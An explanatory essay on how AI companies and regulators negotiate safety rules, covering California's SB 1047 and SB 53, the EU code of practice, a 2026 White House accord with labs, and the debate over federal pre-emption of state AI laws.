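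Putnam distinguished negotiators who choose to break a promise from those who can't get it approved at home. President Woodrow Wilson was in the second group, because he signed the Treaty of Versailles in 1919 but the US Senate refused to ratify it. Negotiators can get better terms if people at home would approve only a few possible deals, so they have a reason to exaggerate how stubborn those people are. A lab can check such a claim from a regulator by talking to legislators, but a regulator cannot easily find out what a lab's board would approve.

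Outside pressure can also help people who already wanted a policy. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy, and the United States agreed to let its domestic oil prices rise to the world level. Putnam argued that some officials in both governments had favoured these measures but had been losing the argument at home. A lab's safety team that wants three more weeks of testing may win its case only when a regulator asks for the same thing.

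### Suspicion on both sides

Some regulators treat a company's support for a rule as a sign that the rule serves the company. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. For example, the U.S. Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to interstate airline routes, approved no new major carriers between 1938 and 1978.

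Some evidence from AI also supports this view. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended a White House meeting in August 2026 about rules for frontier models. The government did not publish the resulting framework, and smaller labs were unhappy. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that Congress needed to see the framework while writing its own rules. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for a "moat" against competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

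A regulator that suspects a company of supporting a safety rule to keep out smaller rivals can check who would pay to comply. A rule that applies only to companies with large revenues does little to keep small rivals out, because it exempts them. The large companies may instead have weakened the rule for themselves, which calls for a different remedy. A company's support for a rule doesn't by itself prove either motive, and if a regulator toughens every term the company accepts, the company will learn to oppose them all.

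Companies that see every rule as a loss also have evidence. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the European Union's data protection law drove about a third of apps out of Google's store and halved the number of new ones. Rules can conflict, too. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), points to laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the data they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and passed 131, by the CCIA's count.

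But companies often overstate what a rule will cost. Before the United States introduced tradable permits for sulphur dioxide in the 1990s, many forecasters expected them to sell for several hundred dollars a ton, but by 1996 they sold for less than $100. The trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. That figure rests on the group's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

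A rule can also benefit the companies it restricts. In the earlier example of two competing labs, each got 10 when both raced and 50 when both held back. If a law made both hold back and its paperwork reduced each lab's payoff by 15, each would still get 35. Even a lab that cared only about how it did relative to its rival would have no reason to object, because the law would reduce both payoffs equally.

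### Warnings before penalties

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that regulators begin with persuasion and punish more severely only if a company keeps breaking the rules. They drew these responses as a pyramid. Most cases end at the wide base, with advice or a warning. Fines are the next level up, followed by criminal charges and, at the top, loss of the company's licence. The regulator moves back down when the company starts to comply.

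Suppose ten labs file their incident reports late, eight of them by mistake. Fining all ten could lead to ten court cases. If the regulator phones every lab first, the call is enough for those eight, and it can use its lawyers only for the two that ignore the call.

Escalating penalties don't require goodwill, so they can work on a company that treats every concession as weakness. Such a company may get away with one or two breaches before the penalties outweigh its gains. That is tolerable for late reports, but not for the release of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Braithwaite later accepted that a regulator may skip the milder steps when the danger is serious enough.

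Ayres and Braithwaite also worried that friendly regulators would end up serving the industry. They suggested giving public-interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in the negotiations, and the right to bring enforcement cases themselves, an arrangement that an unpublished rulebook makes impossible.

The evidence on the pyramid is mixed. Vibeke Nielsen and Christine Parker tested it in 2009 with a survey of Australian businesses. They found little sign that officials matched their responses to a company's behaviour, and only limited signs that doing so improved compliance.

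### Writing rules by consensus

US agencies normally draft a rule, publish it for comment and then issue a final version. In negotiated rulemaking, an agency first brings the affected parties together to agree on a draft. The Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* explains that the parties weigh their priorities and make trade-offs, much as principled negotiation recommends. Supporters such as the lawyer Philip Harter expected the method to save time and prevent lawsuits.

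Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, found that negotiated rulemaking had neither saved much time nor reduced litigation. At the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), negotiated rules took nearly as long as other rules, roughly three years. Opponents challenged six of the twelve negotiated rules in court, a higher rate than for the agency's rules overall. Coglianese suggested that formal negotiation can create new disputes, such as who should take part or whether the final rule matches what the parties agreed.

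Harter replied in 2000 that Coglianese had counted delays unrelated to the negotiations and included rules for which the agency had not properly used the method. By Harter's count, negotiated EPA rules took about a third less time. He also argued that the lawsuits were mostly narrow and left the agreements largely intact. In *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* (2001), Coglianese answered that Harter had no credible evidence for his claim that negotiation also produced better rules.

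Twelve rules are too few to settle the question, especially since the agency chose which rules to negotiate. Harter is right that a lawsuit over a detail does less damage than one over a whole rule. But if the benefits he expected were large, they should have been easier to find. An AI regulator may still want to negotiate because companies know things it does not, but it should not expect an agreement with the companies that took part to prevent lawsuits.

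### California's two attempts

California's SB 1047, introduced in February 2024 by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Without a federal law, the bill would have become a national standard in practice, and technology companies lobbied hard against it, according to Brice (2024) in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*.

Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener changed it. In its letter asking for amendments, the company's first objection was to broad enforcement before any harm had occurred. It wanted to keep a "safety core", which required developers to have safety plans, and to remove terms it considered burdensome. Wiener accepted many of its requests on 15 August.

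The state's attorney general could now sue only once critical harm was imminent or had happened, which Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* calls the most significant change. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. People who spent less than $10 million adapting an open model would not count as its developers, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Wiener also dropped the penalty for perjury and the plan for a new agency.

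In return he got lukewarm support. Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August that the bill was now "halfway" between the original and the version Anthropic had suggested. It thought the benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain, and it still disliked letting a state agency set binding requirements for auditors (Campus Technology, *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*, 2024). OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed.

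The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Wiener had made the bill acceptable to the legislature and more acceptable to one company, but the August amendments had not addressed the objection of the governor, whose signature he also needed.

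Newsom then asked a group of experts for recommendations. Their June 2025 report favoured making companies publish more about their safety work, and Wiener revised SB 53, a smaller bill, to follow it. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047 before August 2024 | SB 1047 as vetoed | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of safety | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care | The developer's own published framework |
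| When the state can sue | For poor safety practices, before any harm | Once critical harm is imminent or done | When a developer breaks its duties to publish, report or follow its framework |
| New oversight body | Frontier Model Division | Board of Frontier Models | None |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |

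SB 1047 would also have required annual outside audits. A draft of SB 53 required audits starting in 2030, but Wiener removed them before the final vote. The companies gained the most from this change and from no longer facing a shutdown requirement. The public kept the published safety plans and incident reports, and employees who report dangers gained legal protection. SB 53's fines are small, but the state can enforce these duties before anyone has suffered harm, which it mostly could not have done under the amended SB 1047.

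Several parties changed their positions. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that followed European or federal rules as already complying with California's. The final law grants a small part of this request by letting the state accept an equivalent federal system for incident reports. Meta, which had opposed SB 1047, called SB 53 a positive step.

Newsom's stated objection cannot fully explain his change of mind, because SB 53 also applies only to models trained with very large amounts of computing power. The weaker duties probably mattered, as did the report, which let him present the law as the result of his own initiative. Two bills are too few to show how much each factor contributed.

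Some of what Wiener gave up has since appeared in other legislation. Illinois now requires safety audits, and in autumn 2026 California created a process for validating AI auditors, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes. A legislature can drop a demand to get one bill passed and raise it again in a later one.

### The European code of practice

The European Union negotiated after it had passed a law. Its AI Act of 2024 places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots. From August 2025, these companies had to document their models and respect copyright, and those with the most powerful models also had to assess and reduce serious risks. The Act lets the European Commission fine them from August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

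The Act left the details to a voluntary code of practice. Independent experts wrote it with comments from about a thousand participants, and published the final text in July 2025. It has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first draft, from November 2024, listed six kinds of large-scale risk for companies to assess. The final compulsory list has four: biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI. It omits large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research, which were in the first draft.

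Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they are obeying the Act. Those that refuse must show it some other way and can expect more questions. Suppose following the code costs a company 10, while its own method would cost 7 and carry a 10% chance of a fine of 60. Refusing costs 13 on average (7 plus an expected fine of 6), so the company signs. If the copyright chapter would cost another company a further 6, signing would cost it 16, so it refuses. Without the Act, refusing would cost nothing and neither company would sign.

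OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and criticized the copyright terms as overreach. Both companies still have to obey the Act, but they turned down one way of proving compliance. Meta's objection may have been sincere. If the code did ask for more than the law, signing it would have meant accepting extra duties in exchange for less risk of a dispute.

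The Commission also took an approach similar to Ayres and Braithwaite's. It said that in the first year it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment, and would help them comply. Companies knew that fines could follow, which gave them a reason to carry out the remaining commitments during that year.

### The White House accord

President Trump signed a one-page accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Basu (2026) summed up part of the message as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

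The accord sets no penalties and names no agency to supervise it. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* adds that the accord does not specify who counts as an independent auditor, what the auditor must test, or whether the findings will be public. The accord does say that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, which gives Congress a text to start from.

On 3 December officials and the companies added dates. According to a Reuters report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, the companies will hire auditors by the end of the year and aim to have their board committees meet by 31 January 2027, and they promised to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by the same day. Outsiders can check whether an auditor has been appointed on time, but they can't tell from a deadline whether the audit will be any good.

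Meta signed the accord after refusing the European code. The accord required less detail and carried no fines, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how much either text changes what companies do.

The accord may have some indirect legal effect. The FTC can punish companies for deceptive statements, and it is already investigating several AI companies. If one of them falsely claimed to be keeping the accord, the agency might treat the claim as deception. But a company could avoid that risk by saying little or by openly leaving the accord. Leaving would be harder if Congress had a bill ready to pass.

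### Who gets to write the rules

As long as Congress has not passed an AI safety law, the states pose the stronger threat of regulation. Technology companies and the Trump administration have therefore tried to override state rules with federal ones (pre-emption). A company's willingness to accept a federal law depends on what it would face without one. The costs below are invented.

| What Congress does | Yearly cost to a company |
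|---|---|
| Nothing, so state laws stay | 30 |
| Sets moderate federal duties that replace state laws | 20 |
| Sets the same duties but lets stronger state laws stand | 32 |
| Replaces state laws with one standard as strong as the strictest | 28 |
| Blocks state laws and adds no duties | 0 |

A company has no reason to accept federal duties if it expects Congress to block state laws without asking for anything in return. If it expects state laws to survive, it would accept moderate or even strict federal duties to avoid complying with many different state rules.

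Supporters of pre-emption first sought the outcome that would burden companies least, a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of the main attempts to override state laws over the following year was a statute.

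Threats still had some effect. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. In February the White House had called a Utah safety bill "unfixable", and the bill died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). But the bill's author, the Republican Doug Fiefia, later won a seat in that senate, and Connecticut passed a broad AI law despite industry requests for a veto.

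Congress then considered a June 2026 draft House bill that would have traded a three-year freeze on state laws on AI development for twice-yearly audits of leading labs, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, worked on it together. A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The freeze also drew opposition from 203 state lawmakers, including Fiefia, who has since said that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

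In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from adding duties for AI developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan proposed letting stronger state laws stand. She also wants disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November.

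The election improved Trahan's bargaining position, but her party still cannot pass a law alone. The Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so they would need at least four Republican votes. They would also need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto. A bill that lets stronger state laws stand may please most Democrats and still be rejected by the Republicans they need or by Trump.

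One possible compromise is a single national standard as strong as the strictest state laws, which would give companies uniform rules while keeping the public's existing protections. Schruers told the panel Keith reported on that his aim was a "harmonized national approach", not pre-emption for its own sake. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which has opposed the administration's attempts at pre-emption, said Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them nationally.

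Such a law could still become outdated, and states could no longer fill the gaps. Congress could therefore make pre-emption expire after two years unless renewed. Companies would then have a reason to support updating the federal standard, because state laws would apply again if pre-emption lapsed.
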